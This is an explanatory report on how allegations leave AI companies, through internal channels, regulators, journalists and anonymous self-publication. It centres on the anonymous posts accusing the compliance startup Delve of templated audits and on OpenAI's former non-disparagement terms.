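# Anonymous Publication and Press Contact as Whistleblowing Routes at AI Companies

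## How allegations leave an AI company

Insiders at a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), meaning its current and former employees and contractors, sometimes know of fraud, skipped safety tests or harm to users before anyone outside does. They can report the matter inside the company, take it to a regulator, bring it to a lawyer or a support group, give it to a journalist, or publish it directly. Customers and other outsiders also make allegations, but they usually know less about what happens inside the company.

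In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting statutes, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that employees are better placed than any regulator to notice a danger because the technology changes fast and few people outside the companies understand it. They report that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits only 16.5%, but they give no such figure for unsafe AI models.

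### The routes

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press or legislators only when that fails. Because a reporter does not meet the people whose complaints the company resolved, this account is better evidence of the order of the steps than of how often the early ones work.

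OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a useful example of how internal reporting works. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, ranks it as the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. Staff can go to a manager, to the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or to an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. A manager learns who is complaining, but OpenAI states that on the Integrity Line it has no access to metadata (such as who sent a message, when and from where) that would identify the person. The compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts on the subject and can pass them up to senior leadership or to the board's safety committee. The company therefore examines a claim about itself, and the public ordinarily sees neither the claim nor the answer. The policy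 lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, but it also tells staff that they are always free to go to an outside authority.

In the United States that authority is often the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling shares and other securities. It accepts anonymous tips, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), and pays awards of 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. An anonymous tipster who wants an award must act through a lawyer, who knows the tipster's name and holds a form the tipster has signed under penalty of perjury. Enforcement staff examine each tip and pass the promising ones to investigators. The agency investigates confidentially and generally will not confirm that it has opened a case, so the public may learn of the matter years later or never. The SEC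 promises to protect a tipster's identity, but a court proceeding can oblige it to hand over documents that reveal the source. A person who has told a newspaper must still tell the agency in time to qualify for an award, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024).

The European Commission has a reporting channel specific to AI, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People can use it if they have a professional connection to the providers that the EU's AI Office supervises, including those of general-purpose AI models. They can send documents without giving a name and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This lets officials question an anonymous source, which newspaper readers cannot do.

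An intermediary is a lawyer, nonprofit or journalist who receives the material first and decides with the source what to do with it. A lawyer or support group usually has to pass the material on. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, from a network of investigative journalists, describes Psst, a nonprofit that offers free legal help and encrypted document storage. Psst also tries to match people at the same employer who hold related information. Clients can remain anonymous or enter a lawyer-client relationship. AIWI runs a narrower service, Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and, according to Ganz and Koch, without revealing confidential information. A lawyer's advice protects the client, and an expert's answer may show that a worry is mistaken, but the regulator or reporter who receives the material next still has to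 verify it for the public.

When someone takes an allegation to a journalist, the reporter and normally an editor learn the person's name and agree not to print it. They also check the allegation. *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) lists what editors at the American broadcaster NPR ask before they agree to withhold a name: whether the public needs the information, whether the reporter could get it elsewhere, whether sources are who they say they are and in a position to know, and what harm they face for speaking. *Confidential sources*, the Online News Association's guide for newsrooms, adds the questions "How do you know that?" and "How else do you know that?" It also tells reporters to look for documents and other witnesses, since an honest source can misremember.

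A source and a reporter need a contact route, which is the address, app or submission system they use to reach each other. Many routes now use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, and the service carrying it cannot read it. The messaging app Signal is a common choice, and some newsrooms run a submission system called SecureDrop.

In self-publication, an insider, a customer or another outsider posts the allegations on a newsletter, forum or code-sharing site, often under a pseudonym, as happened in 2026 with a series of posts about the compliance startup Delve. Readers may never learn who wrote them. Because there is no editor, nobody checks the claims before they appear, and reporters, readers and the accused company check them afterwards, in public. The author may arrange a backup, which is a copy of the published page or file held by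 another service in case the original is deleted.

People also combine these routes. In July 2024, after a formal complaint to the SEC, a letter to the agency's chair asked it to act against OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the letter as representing "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The Washington Post reported the letter first, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which had its own copy, shared it with the Associated Press. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar staff from talking to regulators.

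### Anonymous authors and confidential sources

An anonymous author publishes without any reader or editor knowing who they are, whereas a confidential source is known to a journalist who does not print their identity. The press blurs the distinction by calling confidential sources "anonymous". Ashford-Grooms uses that word for people whom NPR has identified and vetted. AIWI does the same in *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases in which insiders mostly talked to reporters at established outlets. Sandrine Rigaud, an investigative editor, told GIJN that reporters often used to credit even hackers' leaks to an "anonymous source", a habit now in decline.

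The Online News Association considers this usage inaccurate and damaging to newsrooms. It holds that few if any news stories rest on people whose identities the journalists do not know. A caller who refuses to give a name may provide a valuable tip, but the guide treats that tip as a starting point for finding sources the reporter can trust. Potter's guide to the same subject, *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, describes a rare exception in which the New York Times received parts of Donald Trump's tax returns in an unmarked package.

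The distinction matters because readers have different grounds for doubt in each case. In *Is NPR using more anonymous sources in the Trump II era?*, McBride (2025), NPR's public editor, who handles audience complaints, concedes that news consumers cannot judge the credibility of a confidential source and have to trust the journalist's judgement. Her example is an April 2025 NPR story, based on an unnamed source, that the White House was looking for a new defence secretary. Six months later Pete Hegseth still held the post. NPR stood by the story, which may well have been right at the time, but readers could not tell how close the source was to the president. McBride suggested that the reporters go back to their sources, ask what had happened, and add a note. That remedy exists only because someone at NPR knew whom to ask, and because NPR's own reputation suffers when such a story goes wrong.

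When an author posts anonymously, nobody has established that they worked where the posts imply or asked how they know what they assert, and no institution answers for an error. The author could be an insider, a disappointed customer or a competitor. But an anonymous author can publish every document in full, while a newspaper protecting a source may print only a few lines. Readers' doubts then shift from the author to the documents. Provenance is the record of where a document came from and how it reached the person showing it. Corroboration is support for a claim from evidence that does not depend on the person who made it. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document about how chatbots could talk to children. According to AIWI, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, so readers no longer had to trust whoever had leaked it to believe it was real.

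It helps to ask separately whether an editor knows who is making an allegation and whether readers can see the evidence. The AI company examples in the table's top row come from AIWI's collection.

| | Evidence published, in whole or in part | Only an account published |
|---|---|---|
| **An editor knows the person's identity** | Former employees of X and xAI disclosed internal documents for a Washington Post story of February 2026 on the chatbot Grok | Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing spoke to the Financial Times for a story of April 2025 |
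| **No editor knows the person's identity** | The Trump tax pages in the unmarked package; the 2026 posts about Delve | An unsigned comment on a website that accuses a company and offers no documents |

Allegations are weakest when they are posted publicly by someone whose identity reporters don't know, and newsroom rules reflect that. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* bars Associated Press reporters from quoting social media posts when they don't know who the poster really is. Documents can help, because the Online News Association advises that a reporter can cite them and leave out the source who supplied them. AP still wants its reporters to explain, as far as they can, how they got leaked material.

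A person can also fall into two categories at once. Someone who posts under a pseudonym and later gives a reporter their real name becomes a confidential source to that reporter but remains an anonymous author to everyone else. A contact address at the end of the post makes that step possible.

### Which companies, and who watches them

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their insiders mostly reach the public through the press, which was the main route in most of the 16 safety-related cases that AIWI describes. However, AIWI selected those cases, and it would not have heard about a complaint that a company or regulator handled quietly.

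The other group is smaller AI startups, which sell a particular product and get far less steady press coverage. Self-publication appears to play a larger part there, though the evidence is thin. AIWI's collection covers only Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and one prominent case such as Delve is not enough to establish how common the practice is. There are still reasons to expect it, since a small company may have no reporter who follows it closely, and a newspaper's usual description of a source, such as "a former engineer", does little to hide someone's identity when only three people have held the job.

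Private startups also have fewer outsiders looking at them. According to Platt (2023) in *Unicorniphobia*, a company that sells shares to the general public must regularly disclose its finances, business and governance. Financial analysts study it, and short sellers, who profit when its share price falls, have a reason to search for bad news. It also faces a realistic threat of SEC investigations and shareholder lawsuits. A startup that stays private avoids most of this, even when investors value it at over $1 billion.

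Nisli (2026) explains on a law journal's blog that the prohibition on securities fraud also covers private companies, but violations there are harder to detect. Most private fundraising in the United States relies on Regulation D, a set of exemptions that let a company raise money from accredited investors (broadly, wealthy people and institutions) without registering the securities or making the usual public disclosures. The company generally files a notice called Form D, but the SEC does not routinely review in advance what it tells investors, so a fraud can go unnoticed until an investor or whistleblower speaks up.

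Nisli's main example is Nate, a shopping app. The SEC's complaint alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases automatically, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled the vast majority. It also alleges that engineers processed orders by hand during demonstrations to investors, which would have defeated the one check those investors could easily make. Saniger raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022. A news report challenged the claims in June 2022, the next funding round failed, and the company dissolved in January 2023. The SEC and the Department of Justice brought their cases in April 2025, almost three years after the news report.

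Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) account for this difference in scrutiny in *Venture Fraud*. They assume that a stock market listing makes fraud more likely to come to light, so they compare newly listed companies with one another. Those backed by venture capital were 54% more likely to face fraud charges than similar companies without it. Among American venture-backed startups founded since 2000 that had raised at least $10 million, they found detected fraud in 1.85%, a figure that excludes undiscovered fraud. Platt disputes that large private startups are especially dangerous and argues that listed companies have harmful incentives of their own. He objects to new regulation but does not deny that private companies face less scrutiny.

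People disagree about what should happen when someone has serious allegations against an AI company. Supporters of anonymous publication want the evidence to go straight to the public without its author being identified. Companies object to accusations from unaccountable people and to the loss of trade secrets. Supporters of a trusted intermediary want a lawyer, nonprofit or journalist to see the material first. They disagree about five questions: whether readers can test a claim without knowing its author, whether anyone can tell fabricated evidence from real evidence, whether encrypted contact routes hide the sender, what backups achieve, and what the law protects when the audience is the press or the public.

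## The anonymous posts about Delve

Delve is a San Francisco startup whose software helps other companies prove that they handle data securely. Karun Kaushik, its chief executive, and Selin Kocalar, its chief operating officer, dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 to build it. According to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, the company soon reached a valuation of $300 million and joined Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches young startups. Delve advertised its product as using AI automation throughout and told startups they could become compliant "in days, not months".

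In March 2026 an anonymous author on Substack, a newsletter platform, accused Delve of fraud. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), is the first part of a series on "Fake Compliance as a Service". It alleges that the company invented evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and told customers they met standards they did not meet. Delve denies this.

### What Delve sold

Most of the dispute concerns SOC 2, a voluntary standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Large companies often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before they trust it with their data. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's security measures, called controls, and reports whether they exist and work. A Type I report covers the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers them over a period, typically three months for Delve's customers.

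The supplier writes the description of its own systems and may use a template. The auditor has to design the tests, look at the evidence and write the results. The central allegation against Delve is that auditors signed results someone else had written in advance, which would mean that no audit took place. Delve also helped customers with ISO 27001, an international security standard, and with the American law on health records (HIPAA) and the European law on personal data (GDPR).

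### The exposed spreadsheet

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve customers. The sender said that Delve had left a spreadsheet linking to the customers' confidential audit reports open to the public, and that Delve was generating those reports itself.

Kaushik replied to the customers in an email that DeepDelver later published. Kaushik called the anonymous message "AI-generated", dismissed its claims as false and assured customers that their reports remained valid. But Kaushik also confirmed that human error had made public a document containing customer information and links to draft audit reports. Kaushik wrote that Delve had closed access to the document immediately and that no outsider had reached the Delve platform, its integrations with other software or any database of sensitive data. DeepDelver's post, which nobody had edited, contains a minor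 inconsistency about the date of this reply. DeepDelver places it "a few days" after the anonymous email, but Kaushik refers to that email as sent "yesterday".

Both sides therefore agreed from the start that the spreadsheet was real and that Delve had exposed it, but they disagreed about what it proved. According to DeepDelver, Delve then published an article about its audit process saying that "no two audit reports are the same". Anyone who had copied the drafts before Delve closed access could test that statement.

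### The post of March 2026

*The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc., dates the first Substack post to 18 March. DeepDelver claimed to work for a company that had received the December email and had since stopped relying on Delve, and claimed to have investigated with contacts at other customers. By this account, DeepDelver was a customer and never an insider, although many headlines used the word "whistleblower".

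Before making any detailed allegation, DeepDelver gave three links to backups of the post. Two lead to Archive.today, a web archive that operates under several addresses, and the third leads to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine copy's time stamp corresponds to early evening on 18 March in San Francisco, so at least one backup existed on the day of publication.

DeepDelver then gave reporters an address at Proton, an encrypted email service. If Proton blocked the account or reporters got no reply, they were to post a specified hashtag on X with their contact details, and DeepDelver would try to reach them. This fallback did not depend on any of DeepDelver's accounts staying open, but it required reporters to show their interest publicly, where Delve could see it.

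The post also linked to copies of the spreadsheet and several hundred draft reports. DeepDelver acknowledged that the drafts contained people's private information and signatures, and confidential diagrams of customers' systems. The links let readers check the allegations but exposed the customers a second time.

Much of the post describes what it was like to buy from Delve. DeepDelver's employer negotiated the price of a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists) included. Delve had already filled in most of the forms. The employer accepted ready-made minutes of a board meeting that had never happened, a list of ten standard risks, and prepared responses to three simulated security incidents. The process took about four hours plus two hours per employee, whereas the employer needed more than 200 hours when it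 later did the work properly.

Beyond the claims about templates, DeepDelver alleged that Delve recorded some employees as having finished their training, background checks and device checks when they had completed none of the required steps.

The account also incriminates the author's employer. DeepDelver says the employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, sent a prospective client a questionnaire with false answers, and closed deals based on security measures it did not have. People seldom invent such admissions, which makes the story somewhat easier to believe, though the pseudonym removed most of the risk of making them. The employer also had a motive to shift the blame, since its clients could hold it responsible for what it had told them.

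DeepDelver also alleged that two audit firms had handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months, and that both operated from India behind American mailing addresses. Delve had described its auditors as based in the United States. An office in India is not evidence of a bad audit, so the allegation matters mainly because it bears on whether Delve's advertising was accurate. DeepDelver cited company registers and street addresses, which readers can look up, but declined to publish a WhatsApp conversation in which, according to the post, a director of one firm offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together for under $2,000. That is hard to reconcile with the claim near the top of the post that readers could reproduce everything from public sources and the Delve platform.

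DeepDelver named the two founders and several Delve employees as knowing participants. The specific evidence that one of these employees was involved in the report tool was a name typed into a test document. DeepDelver conceded that this was less definitive than the evidence about Kocalar, an email address in one row of the spreadsheet that DeepDelver had matched to an old public document.

### What the text analysis found

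DeepDelver searched the leaked files for repeated wording to test whether Delve generated the reports from a template. Of the 575 text files, DeepDelver set aside 81 ISO 27001 forms. The other 494 were SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

Of the 494 reports, 493 contained a sentence stating that the company had installed "an Endpoint Security Solution", meaning software that protects laptops and similar devices. A vague sentence about cloud infrastructure also appeared in 493, and an ungrammatical one stating that the company "has developed an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. There are probably more files than customers, because the spreadsheet also contained test entries and more than one draft for at least one customer.

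The 99.8% in DeepDelver's analysis is the share of reports that contain a particular phrase, not a measure of how much of any report matches another. Some retellings turned this into a much stronger claim. Analytics Drift, a technology newsletter, reported DeepDelver as alleging that 493 of 494 reports "were 99.8% identical". A commenter in a forum thread, *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, passed on a Reddit summary in which 493 of the 494 "had identical text".

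Elsewhere in the post, DeepDelver makes the broader claim that customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that the rest came from Delve's template. DeepDelver identified one exception, a customer that had written its own detailed description. The broader claim may be right, but a search for three sentences cannot establish it.

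The repeated sentence about endpoint security comes from the system description, which is the customer's part of the report. The repetition is a reason to suspect that customers described protections they did not have, but it is weaker evidence against the auditors.

The Type II reports are directly relevant to the auditors' conduct. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259 reports, including four controls that the auditor claimed it could not test for effectiveness because the relevant event had never occurred. According to these conclusions, no customer had suffered a security incident, made significant changes among its key personnel, or lost a client whose data it then had to delete. The conclusion for the fourth control, insurance against cyberattacks, also cited the absence of incidents, which has nothing to do with whether a company holds a policy. DeepDelver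 wrote that not a single customer was an exception for data deletion, and gave the count as 259 out of 259 for the other three controls. Some of the conclusions were even missing the same word ("because there no security incidents").

Most of these companies could plausibly have gone three months without a security breach, but it is very hard to believe that all of them also kept every client and left every key role unchanged. More likely, somebody wrote the conclusions before looking at the individual companies.

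Other details in the files support this explanation. Some rows of the spreadsheet contained random typing such as "sdf", and DeepDelver found the same letters in the corresponding reports, as one would expect if a script copied spreadsheet values into a template. Drafts for customers who had not yet supplied a description or a signature already contained test results and the auditor's verdict. One sentence had an added "The" in every report after early August 2025 and in none before. A draft with one audit firm's cover carried another firm's licence number.

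All of this concerns drafts, which auditors may have changed afterwards. DeepDelver showed draft and final versions for two customers, reported that the text differed only in the auditor's digital signature, and asserted the same of every company in the spreadsheet. Two examples cannot support a claim that broad, but any customer with both versions of its own report can repeat the comparison.

DeepDelver also examined the "trust pages" that Delve hosts, on which customers show the public what security measures they have. Among 322 pages that listed SOC 2 as their only standard, 321 showed an identical set of 51 controls, and the other also showed controls left over from GDPR. Companies that follow the same standard may well adopt the same controls, so the matching lists are not suspicious in themselves. The serious allegation is that the pages marked these controls as complete before the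 customer had done any work. As evidence, DeepDelver cited the author's own company, whose page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never took place. According to DeepDelver, Delve redesigned the pages in the week before the post and removed the claim of live monitoring, but a customer who had done nothing could still display a full set of green marks.

### Delve's replies

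Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* answered the first post by describing the company's process. According to Delve, its software collects information from customers and helps them put the required controls in place. Delve then gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report, so Delve says it issues no audit reports, real or fake. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, which it described as established, accredited firms that other compliance platforms also use.

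According to Delve, the repetition that DeepDelver found is normal because companies that follow the same standard adopt the same controls. Delve wrote that its templates came from the auditors. It described the board minutes, policies and forms as starting points that customers were responsible for correcting, and said other platforms offer them too. Delve also rejected the allegation that only 14 of its integrations worked, saying it had more than 120 automated "integrations and subservices". It added that it had over 1,700 customers and that attacks were to be expected in such a competitive industry.

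This is a reasonable defence against a large part of the post. Lawyers start from standard contracts and accountants from standard reports without anyone calling it fraud. DeepDelver's employer also accepted the minutes knowing that the board meeting had not happened. Delve plainly denied producing fake evidence or issuing reports, so it is unfair to call its reply a "non-denial denial", as Analytics Drift reported that most observers did.

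However, Delve's defence does not explain the most damaging evidence. Standard controls explain why every report lists the same measures, but not why every report gives the same results, or why results appeared in drafts before customers had described their systems. Templates also do not explain the allegation that Delve marked untrained employees as trained. DeepDelver had advised customers to ask Delve in writing whether it generated the auditors' tests and conclusions, and to insist on a yes or no. Delve's reply does not directly answer that question.

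In early April the founders changed their approach. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and offering every active customer a free new audit and penetration test. It had also halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows", set up direct contact between customers and auditors, and labelled its templates more clearly. Delve admitted no fraud, and it may have made these changes simply to reassure customers. But it had told them in December that their reports were valid, and in March that its auditors were independent and accredited.

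In the rest of the statement, Delve said it now believed that an attacker had bought its product under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a "coordinated smear campaign". The Tech reported that the founders, in a video on 3 April, called the source of the posts "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Infinity Compliance, which dates the statement to 4 April, reported that Delve had been unable to comment earlier because of "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations".

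Kaushik also accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking screenshots and data out of context. Two of the examples are easy to compare with the post:

- Kaushik objected that DeepDelver dismissed Delve's AI while acknowledging that it had completed 70% of a security questionnaire. DeepDelver did give that figure, but went on to write that many of the answers were false, because the AI had relied on policies describing protections the company did not have.
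- Kaushik objected that DeepDelver highlighted one manual integration and ignored more than 600 automated tests. DeepDelver did illustrate the point with one product, but the allegation was that more than 100 integrations were only forms and upload fields. Delve's count of automated tests does not show how many integrations they covered.

### Two explanations of the leak

Delve gave its customers one explanation of the leak in December and the public another in April.

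| | Kaushik's email, December 2025 | Kaushik's statement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Human error made a document public | An attacker bought the product under false pretences and took data |
| **Extent** | Limited to that document, which linked to draft reports | The audit spreadsheet and other internal company data |
| **Access by outsiders** | None to the platform, integrations or sensitive databases | "Numerous instances" of an attacker targeting proprietary information |

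The two are compatible if Delve learned more in between. A malicious customer could have found and copied the spreadsheet that Delve had left open, and taken other files that the December review missed. Even the assurance that no outsider had reached the platform might be defensible, if Kaushik meant break-ins and the attacker had logged in as a paying customer.

But Kaushik did not offer that explanation or mention the human error in April. Someone who read only the April statement would conclude that obtaining the spreadsheet had required a cyberattack, although Delve had already told customers that the document was public. Kaushik published a screenshot that, according to Delve, shows the attacker sending the spreadsheet to a file-transfer service. Such a screenshot can show that someone copied the file, but not whether they had to get past any protection first. Delve mentioned "leading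 cybersecurity firms" but did not name them or include their findings.

The accusation of theft also weakens the accusation of fabrication. If an attacker took the spreadsheet from Delve, the spreadsheet is genuine, even if DeepDelver drew the wrong conclusions from it or somebody altered other files.

Delve has not publicly shown that DeepDelver was the attacker. DeepDelver claimed to have received the December email along with hundreds of other customers, so somebody else may have sent it. The first post lends some support to Delve's suspicions, because it shows that DeepDelver was willing to go further into Delve's systems than the product's menus led. DeepDelver described opening a Delve tool that the employer had not paid for by typing its address into a browser, and trying different requests to Delve's servers until one returned an auditor's name and email address. Neither act amounts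 to stealing the spreadsheet, and whether the law protects a customer who does such things is a separate question.

### The second source and Sim.ai's code

The tool DeepDelver had opened, Pathways, lets companies build automated workflows without writing code. DeepDelver recognised it as SimStudio, a product of the startup Sim.ai, and wrote in the first post that Delve had claimed it built the tool "from the ground up". Sim.ai had also gone through Y Combinator and was a Delve customer. Its code is open source, so anyone may use it if they follow the licence.

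A second post followed on 30 March, according to Analytics Drift. For this part of the series *Delve*, DeepDelver asked Sim.ai for comment, as a reporter would have. Sim.ai's chief executive replied, in an email that DeepDelver published, that the company had no agreement allowing Delve to sell Sim.ai's product under another name and had not known about Pathways until the first post. But the chief executive also wrote that Sim.ai had known Delve wanted to use the open-source code for something, and had tried without success to sell Delve a partnership. Because the code was open source, the chief executive added, "there's nothing we can really do about it".

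This exchange supports the conclusion that Delve built a commercial product on Sim.ai's code without telling Sim.ai. DeepDelver presented it as evidence of theft, which is a stronger claim. Kaushik's April statement confirmed that Delve had used an open-source repository. Kaushik wrote that the repository's Apache 2.0 licence explicitly permits commercial use and that Delve had "significantly rebuilt" the code.

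That answers the charge of theft but not the complaint that Delve gave Sim.ai no credit. The Apache licence requires anyone who distributes copies of the software to include the licence and keep the original notices, so whether Delve broke it depends partly on whether Delve distributed the code or only ran it on its own servers. TechCrunch's *The reputation of troubled YC startup Delve has gotten even worse* (2026) and Open Source For You's *Delve Accused Of Passing Open Source AI Tool As Its Own* both attributed the licensing claim to DeepDelver. Credit also matters to what Delve told its customers, since the licence gives no permission to claim that a product is entirely one's own work.

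The second post also drew on a new source, whom DeepDelver called "the whistleblower". This person's material included a plan that listed which folders of Sim.ai's code to copy. DeepDelver also published AI-generated notes of a sales call between Delve and Sim.ai in April 2025, and cited entries from Delve's project-tracking software. Such files could have come from an insider or from an intruder of the kind Delve described a few days later. DeepDelver did not explain how the source had obtained them. An editor might have queried the call notes, which put the call at 10:28 in the evening and schedule a follow-up for 4:30 that same afternoon, though a wrong time-zone setting could explain the discrepancy.

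For some claims, DeepDelver gave readers no documents and referred instead to private messages between members of Delve that could not be shared. One such message was the only proof offered that a well-known company had bought Pathways for more than $50,000. The first post had asked readers to judge documents, but in the second DeepDelver was partly acting as a journalist with a confidential source, except that readers did not know DeepDelver's identity and no newsroom was responsible for the reporting.

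DeepDelver planned a five-part series. Career Ahead's *Delve Whistleblower Reveals Alleged Fake Compliance Evidence* reports that after Kaushik denied fabricating evidence, DeepDelver published more material, including a video and messages from the workplace chat service Slack.

### Customers, investors and lawsuits

Analytics Drift reported that the first post gathered 835 points on the technology forum Hacker News within hours and that Delve disabled its page for booking product demonstrations. Posts on X about the allegations drew millions of views, according to The Tech.

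LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that passes software developers' requests to different AI models, publicly left Delve. Tech and Business' *Delve Whistleblower Returns With Alleged Receipts on 'Fake Compliance'* reports that LiteLLM cited Delve's controversial reputation and that DeepDelver published new allegations within days. At the time, LiteLLM was also dealing with an attack that had planted malicious code in it and led to a data breach at Mercor, which hires scientists, doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models. Infinity Compliance describes LiteLLM's move to Vanta, another compliance company, as part of an effort to strengthen its compliance after the attack, so the posts were probably not the only reason.

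Y Combinator removed Delve from its public directory. Kocalar confirmed on X in early April that "YC and Delve have parted ways", a phrase that leaves open who ended the relationship and why. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve in 2025, deleted posts about the investment and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. These decisions show that the allegations had become damaging for anyone associated with Delve, but they are not independent evidence that the allegations were true, since an investor or accelerator may distance itself from a scandal before it knows the facts.

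The Delve case reached the courts indirectly, through lawsuits over the breach at Mercor. People whose data the attackers had exposed began suing Mercor in April 2026. One suit also names Delve and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, as defendants, according to a Business Insider report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The plaintiffs in that suit say that Delve certified BerriAI's compliance with industry standards and that a "whistleblower" exposed misconduct at Delve. ComplianceHub.Wiki's breakdown of five suits includes one, filed on 1 April in the federal court for Northern California, that names only Mercor as a defendant.

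To win against Delve, the plaintiffs would have to connect its work for BerriAI to their own losses. Proving that Delve's reports were worthless would not be enough, because someone could slip malicious code into a product even after a thorough SOC 2 audit. The complaint refers to a whistleblower, but this adds no evidence to the anonymous posts. If the suit proceeds, however, the court could order Delve to hand over records of how it prepared BerriAI's reports, which DeepDelver had no power to do.

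On 9 April The Tech still identified the author only by pseudonym. Kocalar had confirmed by then that Delve would continue operating, and the company's offer of free re-audits took effect that month, Infinity Compliance reported. Those re-audits could test the original reports better than anything DeepDelver published, if the new auditors work independently of Delve and customers disclose the findings.

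## The case for publishing anonymously

DeepDelver claimed to be a customer of Delve, with no job or shares there to lose. Insiders at AI companies usually have both, and supporters of anonymous publication argue that those who give their names suffer serious consequences. They also argue that the internal and official routes that would spare insiders the publicity often fail, and that good evidence is convincing whether or not anyone knows who supplied it.

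This argument comes mostly from insiders and the groups that advise them, including AIWI and its partner The Signals Network. In a statement that AIWI publishes, The Signals Network tells insiders that "exposing wrongdoing doesn't have to include revealing one's identity", but adds that anonymity carries risks and that people should see a lawyer as early as possible. AIWI also warns that anonymity can fail, and cites a report that OpenAI used a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. Both groups defend keeping an insider's name from the public, whether the insider is a confidential source or an anonymous author, but neither advises insiders to post documents on a newsletter under a pseudonym.

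### What it costs to be named

The terms that OpenAI set for departing staff until May 2024 are the best-documented example of the risk of speaking under one's own name. The company asked them to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the terms on 17 May, as writing that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the clause would have stopped people from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts.

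Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay, which for many was worth millions of dollars. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. In a LessWrong comment on 11 May, he estimated the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", he said, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He still had to respect the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

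Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the Vox story that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He agreed that the provision should not have existed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained leaked documents that tied equity to these terms and had reportedly been signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures suggest that Altman approved the terms, but they do not prove that he read them closely.

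OpenAI apologised, told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, and dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. It also released former staff from the clause unless the promise was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he had kept his equity, according to Sizzltek Wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. He therefore did not lose the $2 million that had been at risk.

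The threat still appears to have worked for years. AIWI reports that OpenAI had used such terms since about 2017 and cites an estimate that over 500 people may have signed. Only five have publicly confirmed that the company released them from the terms. Because the agreement barred signers from mentioning it, the public could learn of it only from someone who had refused to sign or was willing to break it.

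Private companies have other ways to put pressure on staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that employees of a private AI company usually cannot sell their shares freely and must wait for sales the company arranges. An employee who has fallen out with management may therefore be unable to sell shares worth a fortune. They also cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Koch founded AIWI, so this is an advocate's account, but it is plausible, and the pressure it describes does not depend on any company carrying out a threat.

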